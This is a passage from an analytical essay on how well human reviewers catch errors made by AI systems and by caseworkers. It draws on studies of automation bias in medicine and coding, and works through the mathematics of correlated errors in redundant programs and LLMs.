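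In the same year Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people generalise from an LLM's successes. They collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations of a model's performance on one question after seeing its answer to another. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes led them to trust it on questions where it was unreliable.

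Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the error rates are out of date. It is less clear whether the mismatch persists, but at least one anecdote from 2026 suggests it does. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) had to sort thousands of typed responses into attempts at an answer and refusals, such as "I don't know" or a blank. Two of the researchers did this by hand and hardly ever disagreed. They had planned to check their work with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the idea because both models were unreliable at the task. The paper gives no error rate, and better instructions might have helped, but few supervisors would think to check whether a system could recognise "I don't know".

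LLM errors are also hard to spot from the quality of the writing, because the models write fluently whether or not the content is right. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed 100 replies that an LLM had drafted to real patients' messages at Stanford Health Care and found at least one error in 57 of them. The rate across all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers drew half of the sample from drafts that an automated checker had already flagged. The physician marked faults of clinical reasoning in 54 drafts and faults of communication or readability in 16, so a reader who relied on bad writing to reveal errors would have missed most of them.

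Reviewers overlook errors in fixed-rule programs for a different reason. If one caseworker forgets that the first $200 of earnings is exempt, her decisions will differ from her colleagues', and a supervisor who sees both may ask why. If a program lacks the exemption, its decisions will all be consistent with each other, which looks like good administration. A supervisor will notice the fault only if she works through a claim with earnings herself. A trained classifier may be even harder for her to check if it returns only a score, without reasoning.

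### How a ready answer changes the reader

Reviewers can also doubt their own knowledge. A supervisor who reads a claim and realises that she doesn't know the rule will look it up. Reviewers seem less likely to notice the gap and check when an answer is already on the screen.

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. Some people could consult an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that it nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the LLM declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with it declined 6%. In the second experiment, which replaced the LLM's live answers with stored wrong ones, the figures were 44% and 3%.

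In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, people without the LLM got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. People with it got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76. Since people with the LLM answered more questions but got fewer right, its wrong suggestions must have replaced some answers that people had right or could have worked out, as well as filling gaps.

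Other participants in the third experiment earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under that rule, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. People with the LLM available still declined only 2% of the questions, got 17% right and about 81% wrong, and lost an average of 6.4 cents per question. People without the LLM declined 21%, got 33% right and lost an average of about 1.3 cents.

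Stronger reminders helped a little. When the payment rule appeared before every question, people with the LLM declined 8% of questions and people without it declined 41%. Those with the LLM also asked for advice less often, 4.5 times in six questions compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. In a final experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it now often does in search engines, and the results were much the same. Since money changed people's behaviour somewhat, they were evidently still able to doubt the LLM, but they mostly didn't make the effort.

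The experiments don't show that this is peculiar to machines, because no group received the same wrong answers from a person. They also used film trivia and advice that was almost always wrong, and nobody knows whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as much if the advice were usually right. Earlier work on advice-taking suggests the opposite tendency. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people used artificial advisers less than would have benefited them. These results may differ because people discount advice when they already have an opinion and rely on it heavily when they have none. If so, a reviewer is less likely to catch a wrong decision when she sees the system's answer before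 forming her own view.

### Looking in the right place

A reviewer who suspects an error still has to find evidence of it. The most detailed account of reviewers failing to do so comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise an LLM-based coding agent, a system that writes and edits code on request. Each person completed six short tasks, and in two of them the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

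In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the error, and even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed it. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should be zero. In a benefits office, if the missing rule concerned earnings, the corresponding test would be to rework a claim that includes earnings.

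Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect and recorded how far each one got.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of those at the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Agent produced code with a hidden defect | 71 | |
| Person made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 92% |
| Person checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
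| Person recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Person fixed it | 26 | 87% |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Misdirected checking was the largest source of missed defects. Nearly everybody did some checking, but many only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. That last habit has no close equivalent in the review of human work, because a supervisor who asked a caseworker to check her own sums would probably not count the reply as a second opinion.

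People who missed a defect seldom knew it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time spent on a task was a better sign of a miss. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Making the repair also takes time, so more careful reading doesn't explain the whole gap.

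Skill and feedback both helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They recognised more of the defects without checking more often, apparently because they aimed their checks better.

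The improvement may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the latter group, so the exact figures mean little. But several people said in interviews that they stop examining an agent's work once it has been right for a while, which is consistent with the drop. This suggests a problem for reviewers of accurate systems, who will see long runs of correct decisions between errors.

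The 39% catch rate isn't an estimate for coding agents in general. The researchers planted defects that would pass the checks, and catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The participants also knew that nobody would use the code. Because all the code came from an agent, the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more defects in a colleague's code.

### Errors of omission

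The refund defect was hard to find partly because it was an omission. A reviewer can check a false statement against the file, but to notice that something is missing, she has to know it should be there.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well 800 people could spot different kinds of error in AI-written arguments. Each person read one argument about whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers took sound arguments and edited some of them to remove a necessary step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. Readers flagged an error in 69% of the arguments with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the arguments that contained no error, so some of the 39% were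 probably lucky guesses.

These were faults in reasoning on moral questions, where the verdict is open to argument, and everybody was looking for an error because they had been asked about errors. A busy reviewer may do worse. But a caseworker's supervisor has a rulebook, which makes a missing step easier to notice.

Tone also mattered. Phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a reader would flag an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. A reader who would have flagged 60% of the arguments would then flag about 48%. The estimate covers sound arguments as well as flawed ones, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Readers reported about the same trust in the system with either tone, so asking about trust would not have revealed the effect.

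Review also changes the mix of errors. Suppose a system makes 50 contradictions and 50 omissions, and supervisors catch them at the rates in this experiment. About 15 contradictions and 30 omissions survive, so omissions rise from half of the errors to two thirds. The same should happen when a doctor discards the AI drafts that look wrong and sends the rest. The drafts she sends will contain fewer errors than the whole set, but a larger share of those errors will be subtle.

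False alarms are a reason not to solve this by telling reviewers to be more suspicious. In the running example, the system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If all the errors were omissions, supervisors who flagged decisions at these rates would flag 39 of the errors and about 1,530 correct decisions. About one in 40 flagged decisions would be wrong. A supervisor who keeps finding that the decisions she flagged were correct will sensibly start to flag fewer, so she will raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors.

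An AI system that marks suspicious findings can mislead reviewers when it fails to mark one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), José Daniel Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an example. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without prompts from an AI system. Of the cancers that the system failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

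That experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately filled it with difficult cases. The same review describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Readers may well have missed some of the cancers the AI missed, but in that programme they still found more cancers overall with its help.

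### Interpreting the evidence and fixing the decision

Even a reviewer with the evidence in front of her can misread it. Automation bias is clearest at this step.

The best-known measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which José Daniel Sánchez recounts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but actually written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

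Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

The gap slightly overstates the harm from incorrect suggestions, because correct ones presumably helped. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on the result. The unrealistic error rate is harder to interpret. The system was wrong in 30% of cases, which gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious, but they still followed it. A real system with rarer errors might get even less scrutiny, though it would also mislead its users on far fewer patients.

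Wrong explanations can do similar harm. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial in which 111 medical students received AI explanations. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones produced no significant gain. Qualified physicians can be misled too. José Daniel Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received LLM advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because they had all taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

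A reviewer's own skill may also decline if a machine does most of the work. At four Polish endoscopy centres, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because three months is short and the patients may have differed between the two periods. If the effect is real, it matters to an agency that relies on experienced caseworkers to review a system, because the agency also needs a way for caseworkers to gain that experience.

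Reviewers can also fail to correct a machine's errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a misspelled drug name, outdated vaccination advice, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to epocrates' summary. Only one physician corrected all four.

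Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% failed to fix each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit shows that someone read the draft, but not that they checked it for the right things. A hospital that counted edited drafts as reviewed would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

The diabetic emergency was an omission, and only five physicians caught it. But no more than seven caught any single error, so the experiment offers little support for the idea that omissions are especially hard to see. It does show that clinical importance didn't make an error easy to notice. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and most of the drafts had given them no reason to doubt it.

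Some review works much better than this. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians edit LLM-drafted discharge notes for 50 cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians deleted these from the note, and the least experienced did not. This is only one error, and it should be an easy kind to catch because it is a specific false statement that the reader can check in the record.

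Editing may also have done some harm. Three other physicians, who didn't know how each note had been written, rated the untouched drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and the edited versions 4.38. Completeness fell from 4.34 to 4.23, while the notes became more concise. The difference is small and disappeared in a smaller analysis that counted each case only once per rater, and the raters agreed only weakly about correctness. But reviewers may sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, and a catch rate doesn't measure that.

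### Whether people catch human errors any better

Catch rates of about a third are similar to those found when people review each other's work. Scientific journals have tested this by sending their referees papers with planted errors. Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported in 1998 that they had inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, who commented on an average of two. Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a similar test in 2008 with 607 of the journal's reviewers and nine major errors per paper. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%. Training made little difference.

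Those rates are about as low as in the message experiment, where physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. The tasks are too different to compare directly, because a referee who has found two fatal flaws in a paper has little reason to list the other seven, while each faulty message had only one error to find. But the referees were experts reviewing papers that appeared to be by human authors, and they still missed most of the errors. Low catch rates for machine errors are therefore not evidence of a special problem unless reviewers would have caught human errors more often.

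In a small but direct comparison of omissions, Song and colleagues found six LLM drafts that left out something relevant and checked them against the notes that six physicians had each written by hand for the same patients. Of those 36 notes, 21 left out the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues suggest that the items weren't very important. Whether or not they are right, a reviewer of the human notes would have faced the same omission more than half the time.

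In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues showed 505 people the same comments on news stories and varied only the authorship label. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. Some people were told that a human wrote the comments, some that an AI did, and some that the two worked together, while others saw no label. On a scale of 1 to 5 for logical accuracy, the fallacious comments scored 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. The label made no clear difference to the ratings of sound comments.

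The human label, rather than the AI label, made the fallacies more acceptable, which suggests that reviewers don't defer to machines as such. The human label also raised scores well above those of unlabelled comments, and people who saw a label that put a human first spent about three minutes less on the task. They seem to have given a human commenter the benefit of the doubt. But comments on news stories are very different from medical advice, and a reader has less reason to defer to an anonymous commenter, human or machine, than to a system the hospital has bought.

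In the closest medical test, reported by José Daniel Sánchez, physicians received the same incorrect advice, but some were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both groups. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to follow advice when unsure, whoever gives it.

Experiments with labels can't fully settle whether machine errors are harder to catch than human ones, because they remove the differences between the two that might matter. Real LLM errors may be more fluent than human ones, occur on easier cases or involve different gaps. A full comparison would collect errors that caseworkers and a system had made on the same claims, hide who made each one, and give them all to the same supervisors. None of these experiments did that. The evidence shows that reviewers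 often miss machine errors and that several features make an error easy to miss, but it doesn't establish that machine errors are harder to catch overall.

### Counting the errors that survive

In the running example, suppose supervisors catch 60% of the caseworkers' 200 errors but only 10% of the system's 100. Then 80 of the caseworkers' errors and 90 of the system's reach claimants, even though the system makes half as many errors.

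Those catch rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With these error rates, the two sides leave the same number of surviving errors when

$$c_m = 2c_p - 1$$

where $c_p$ and $c_m$ are again the catch rates for the caseworkers' errors and the system's. If supervisors catch 60% of the caseworkers' errors, they need to catch only 20% of the system's for the two to be level.

| Caseworker errors caught | System errors caught | Caseworker errors that survive | System errors that survive |
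|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 80 | 90 |
| 60% | 33% | 80 | 67 |
| 29% | 33% | 142 | 67 |
| 90% | 33% | 20 | 67 |

The 33% is roughly the share of errors that the physicians caught in AI-drafted messages, and the 29% is the share that the referees caught in their first paper. Neither figure comes from a benefits office, so the table shows only how much the result depends on these rates. If supervisors are as bad at catching human errors as referees are, the system does much better than the caseworkers. If they catch 90% of the caseworkers' errors, perhaps because they know each caseworker's weak spots, the system does much worse unless they also catch at least 80% of its errors. To find out which row applies to it, an agency has to plant some errors of both kinds in its own files and count how many its supervisors find.

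The same arithmetic limits the damage complacency can do. If supervisors who had been catching a share c of errors stop catching any, the number that survive rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c). At a catch rate of 10%, the increase is only 11%, from 90 errors to 100. At 60%, the number becomes two and a half times as large. If a new version of the system makes only 50 errors, and supervisors trust it so completely that they catch none, all 50 survive, which is still far fewer than 90. Complacency can cancel out a gain this large only where review was already catching a good share of the errors.

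## The arithmetic of errors that occur together

The counts of surviving errors so far have been averages, but an agency has to deal with the errors in each particular month, and clustering makes some months far worse than others. The difference depends on error correlation, the degree to which an error in one case, or by one decider, makes an error in another more likely.

### The same average, a wider spread

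Suppose an agency makes n decisions, each with the same chance p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors are correlated. With p fixed, a fault that makes two decisions wrong together more often also makes them right together more often, so the average number of errors doesn't change.

The spread does change. Let r be the correlation between any two decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always both right or both wrong. The variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of p(1 − p) for each decision and rp(1 − p) for each ordered pair of decisions. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, which gives

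$$\text{variance} = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

The table applies this to the running example, with 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 1%. The middle column is p + r(1 − p), the chance that a second decision is wrong if the first one is.

| Correlation r | Chance a second decision is wrong, given one error | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
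| 0.1 | 11% | 100 | 315 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 matters across 10,000 decisions, because they form about 50 million pairs and each pair adds a little to the variance. In the last row, the standard deviation is three times the average. Since no month can have fewer than zero errors, most months must fall below the average of 100 and a few must go far above it.

The formula assumes that every pair of decisions is equally correlated, which suits a single system better than an office of caseworkers. Suppose the 100 caseworkers err in 2% of cases, and r is 0.1 between two decisions by the same caseworker but 0 between decisions by different ones. Each caseworker handles 100 files, so the factor in brackets becomes 1 + 99r and the standard deviation is about 46 errors. If the same correlation held across all 10,000 files, it would be about 443. Dividing the work limits the effect of one caseworker's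 misunderstanding to her own 100 files, but it doesn't protect against a misleading form that all 100 caseworkers use.

### What a second opinion adds

Similar algebra applies when two deciders look at the same case, although r now measures how far their failures coincide. If each fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

In the earlier example, supervisors catch 60% of the caseworkers' 200 errors and miss 80. Suppose a second supervisor with the same catch rate also checks every file. If her misses are independent of the first supervisor's, both miss 16% of the errors, which is 32. If the correlation between their misses is 0.3, both miss 46. At a correlation of 1, the second supervisor misses the same errors as the first, so all 80 remain undetected.

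In the example, supervisors caught only 10% of the system's errors. Even a fully independent second supervisor would leave 81 of the 100 errors uncaught, so correlation is hardly worth addressing until the catch rate improves. Correlation matters most when each decider seldom fails. Two deciders who each fail in 1% of cases will both fail in one case in 10,000 if their failures are independent, and in about 11 in 10,000 if r is 0.1.

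For numerical judgements, such as the length of a sentence, an agency or court can average several opinions. If the error in each estimate has variance s², the error in the average of k estimates has variance

$$s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right]$$

Only the second term shrinks as k grows, so the variance never falls below rs². Suppose judges' errors have a standard deviation of two years and a correlation of 0.25. Averaging four judges' estimates reduces the standard deviation to 1.3 years, and averaging 100 reduces it to just over one year. Four independent judges would reduce it to one year. In general, averaging any number of estimates whose errors have correlation r can do no better than averaging 1/r independent ones.

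### Why separate work doesn't produce separate errors

Deciders who never communicate do not necessarily fail independently. Software engineers assumed independence in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this assumption fails.

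Let q(x) be the chance that a newly built decider gets case x wrong. Two teams that work separately each fail on that case with probability q(x), so both fail with probability q(x)². This step grants the teams complete independence. To find how often both fail in practice, we average over all the cases that arrive:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q^2] = E[q]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

E[q] is the average error rate, so the first term is the rate at which errors would occur together if they were independent. The second term is the variance in difficulty across cases, which can't be negative.

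Suppose a tenth of benefit claims are tricky and 10% of deciders get them wrong, while every decider gets the rest right. The average error rate is 1%, so if errors were independent, two deciders would both fail on 0.01% of claims. They actually both fail on 10% × 10% of the tricky tenth, which is 0.1% of all claims, or ten times as many. Once the first decider fails, we know the claim is tricky, so the chance that the second will fail rises from 1% to 10%. In the notation of the earlier formulas, r is Var(q) divided by p(1 − p), or about 0.09.

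Failures stop being independent when some cases are harder than others. If every case were hard enough that half of all deciders got it wrong, their failures would be common but still independent. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both coins on each throw. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of throws instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

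The gap can be much larger for programs that seldom fail. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, but under their formula it takes 17. They made up the figures for how difficulty varies across inputs because nobody had measured it, so the example shows that assuming independence can cause an error this large, but not that it usually does.

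Voting can also make errors more likely. If 60% of deciders would get a case wrong, a majority vote of three will be wrong 65% of the time, and adding more voters pushes that figure towards 100%. A low average error rate doesn't rule such cases out. Partly for this reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, and r in the formulas above is best read as a summary that leaves out how difficulty varies from case to case.

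The same reasoning explains why errors cluster in some months. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model by Hughes for physical equipment, in which operating conditions take the place of cases. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps and needs only one. If the first pump fails, conditions are probably harsh, so the second is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, certain conditions stop every pump, and the spare is useless. For an agency, harsh conditions might be the month when a complicated new rule takes effect. Then q is the error rate in a given month, and its variance across months produces the correlation between decisions made in the same month.

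For hardware, Littlewood cites estimates that when one component fails, the chance that a common cause has also disabled the others is between 0.07 and 0.4. In his example, a system that needs two of its three components to work must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but on only about 0.5% with realistic common causes.

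### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more.

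Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such tests, roughly a tenth of the actual number. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Sharing a university didn't explain this, because programs from both universities had the same faults. Some of the shared faults were gaps in the geometry. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The student with the most experience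 of this kind of programming also made mistakes that others had made.

Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend beyond this one problem and that it did not make voting useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that in the same data, a majority of three programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. However, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The experiment was controversial, and Knight and Leveson answered advocates of N-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

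Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common shared fault was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

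Voting still reduced failures, to an average of 131 across all possible trios, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program total, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. A vote removes a fault that only one of the three programs has, but not one that two of them share, and the worst trio failed 419 times.

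### Building in differences on purpose

If variation in difficulty makes deciders fail together, one remedy is to build them so that they find different cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods. With methods A and B, the chance that both programs fail becomes

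$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q_A]\,E[q_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(q_A, q_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the negative case, two programs can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose method A goes wrong only on claims with self-employed income, method B goes wrong only on claims with foreign pensions, and no claim has both. Then the two methods will never fail on the same claim.

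Littlewood and colleagues warn that this may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, because they knew of no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They conclude more modestly that when only one of two programs has to work, using different methods should do better than using the same method twice, if the methods are equally reliable. They add that this doesn't always hold for majority voting among three programs.

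The proviso about reliability matters because a more diverse pair of programs can be worse if one of them is less reliable. In the tricky-claims example, two programs built by the same method fail together on 0.1% of claims. Suppose the agency keeps one, which gets 1% of claims wrong, and replaces the other with a program that has unrelated errors but gets 15% wrong. The new pair will fail together on 1% × 15% of claims, or 0.15%.

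Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the conditions under which people develop software would do little to reduce correlated failures. The same seems to be true of LLMs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 LLMs write programs for 224 problems and measured how much majority voting helped. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was 27%. Rewording the request made almost no difference.

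Debugging makes each version of a program more reliable, but it may also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Testing could, for example, remove the faults peculiar to each version and miss the ones they share.

### Fewer errors against larger clusters

The benefits agency faces a similar trade-off when it chooses between the system and the caseworkers. Suppose the system makes 50 errors in 99% of periods and 5,050 in the other 1%, perhaps because a faulty update makes it misread half of the claims. Its average is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 5,050 = 100 errors per period, and r = 0.25. The caseworkers' errors are independent and total about 200 in every period. For simplicity, this comparison leaves out review.

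If harm is proportional to the number of errors, the system does half as much harm as the caseworkers. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors in a period, the caseworkers score about 200², or 40,000. The system scores

$$0.99 \times 50^2 + 0.01 \times 5{,}050^2 \approx 258{,}000$$

which is more than six times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the one bad period in a hundred. The two options break even if harm grows with roughly the 1.4th power of the number of errors.

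It is reasonable to assume that harm is proportional to the number of errors when each error hurts one person and the damage doesn't depend on what happens to anyone else. A patient who receives the wrong dose is no worse off because a stranger in another town received one too. The assumption is also reasonable when nobody appeals, because no queue forms. Harm grows faster than the number of errors when correcting them requires something scarce, such as tribunal hearings or emergency payments, and delay causes further harm. A family that waits two weeks for a corrected payment may borrow from relatives, but one that waits a year may lose its home.

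The square is a severe version of this, since it makes each error in the bad period 101 times as harmful as one in an ordinary period. A simple queue gives a less extreme test. Suppose the appeals office can correct 500 errors promptly in each period. It can then handle all of the caseworkers' errors, but it can handle all of the system's only in ordinary periods. In the bad period, 4,550 claimants have to wait, and clearing the queue takes about ten more periods because each one brings another 50 errors. If we ignore the effect on those later claimants, the system does more harm overall once a delayed correction is more than 3.2 times as harmful as a prompt one, which seems quite possible for people who live on benefits.

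Harm could also grow more slowly than the number of errors, because many identical errors are easier to notice and to reverse together. Finding out how often this happens would require studying past mass failures.

The comparison has also favoured the caseworkers by treating their errors as independent, even though they share training, forms and managers. A correlation of just 0.01 across the whole office raises their squared score from about 40,000 to 60,000, and a correlation of 0.11 raises it to the system's level. The caseworkers would reach that level if, for example, they made 45 errors in nine periods out of ten and 1,595 in the tenth, after a badly worded circular, which still averages 200 per period. An agency that has never measured the correlation in its own office can't assume that it is below 0.11. The comparison therefore depends as much on measured correlations for people and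 for models as it does on their error rates.

Lowering the error rate may not reduce the clusters of errors. Littlewood suggests that common failures may differ in kind from individual ones, so that a lot of work on individual components barely reduces the common failures. If the agency's developers halve the system's ordinary errors from 50 to 25 but don't prevent the faulty update, its average falls from 100 to about 75, but its squared score falls by less than 1%.

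Limiting how many claims one fault can affect works much better. Suppose the agency tries every update on a tenth of its claims first and finds the fault before extending it to the rest. The bad period then produces 550 errors instead of 5,050. The average drops to 55 and the squared score to 5,500, far below the caseworkers' 40,000. This only works if somebody finds the fault during the trial.

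## How far the errors of people and of models coincide

The last comparison between the agency's caseworkers and its system used invented correlations. Researchers have measured some real ones, mostly by giving several LLMs the same questions and comparing their errors. The overlap shows how much a second opinion adds. It is less informative about how many of one system's cases go wrong in the same month, but the two are related, because a model that makes the same error every time it answers a question will probably also make it for every claimant in very similar circumstances.

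### One model, asked many times

LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Averaging these answers reduces the error only slightly if their errors are strongly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. On one data set, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty answers with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, so averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error by less than 5%. On the other three data sets, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.91.

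Averaging a model's answers to a question reduces error only a little, because most of the error is the distance between the model's typical answer and the truth. Individual answers scatter almost independently around the typical one, so averaging removes the scatter, but the scatter is small to begin with.

Rewording the question has some effect on a model's errors. Some models' runs used different versions of the instructions, and in six models the differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variance in the errors, which is small compared with the error that all the runs share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which an LLM's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, and neither new instructions nor more randomness solved the problem. Rewording can still change an individual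 decision, so an agency can't assume that a claimant would have got the same answer if she had phrased her form differently.

Different models are somewhat less likely than copies of one model to all be wrong at once. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested both in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on hints from one another. In 9.0% of cases, copies of Claude Opus that read the record of a game all misread a teammate who had received a hint. Four different Claude models all did so in 7.5% of cases, even though they were less accurate individually.

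### Different models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues tested on a much larger scale whether different models make different errors. They used the published answers of LLMs on two leaderboards (public rankings by test score), Stanford University's Helm and one from the company HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option.

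| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Wrong options per question | 3 | 9 for most questions |
| Agreement expected if wrong answers were random | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Actual average agreement | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Pairs that agreed more than chance predicts | 97.5% | 100% |

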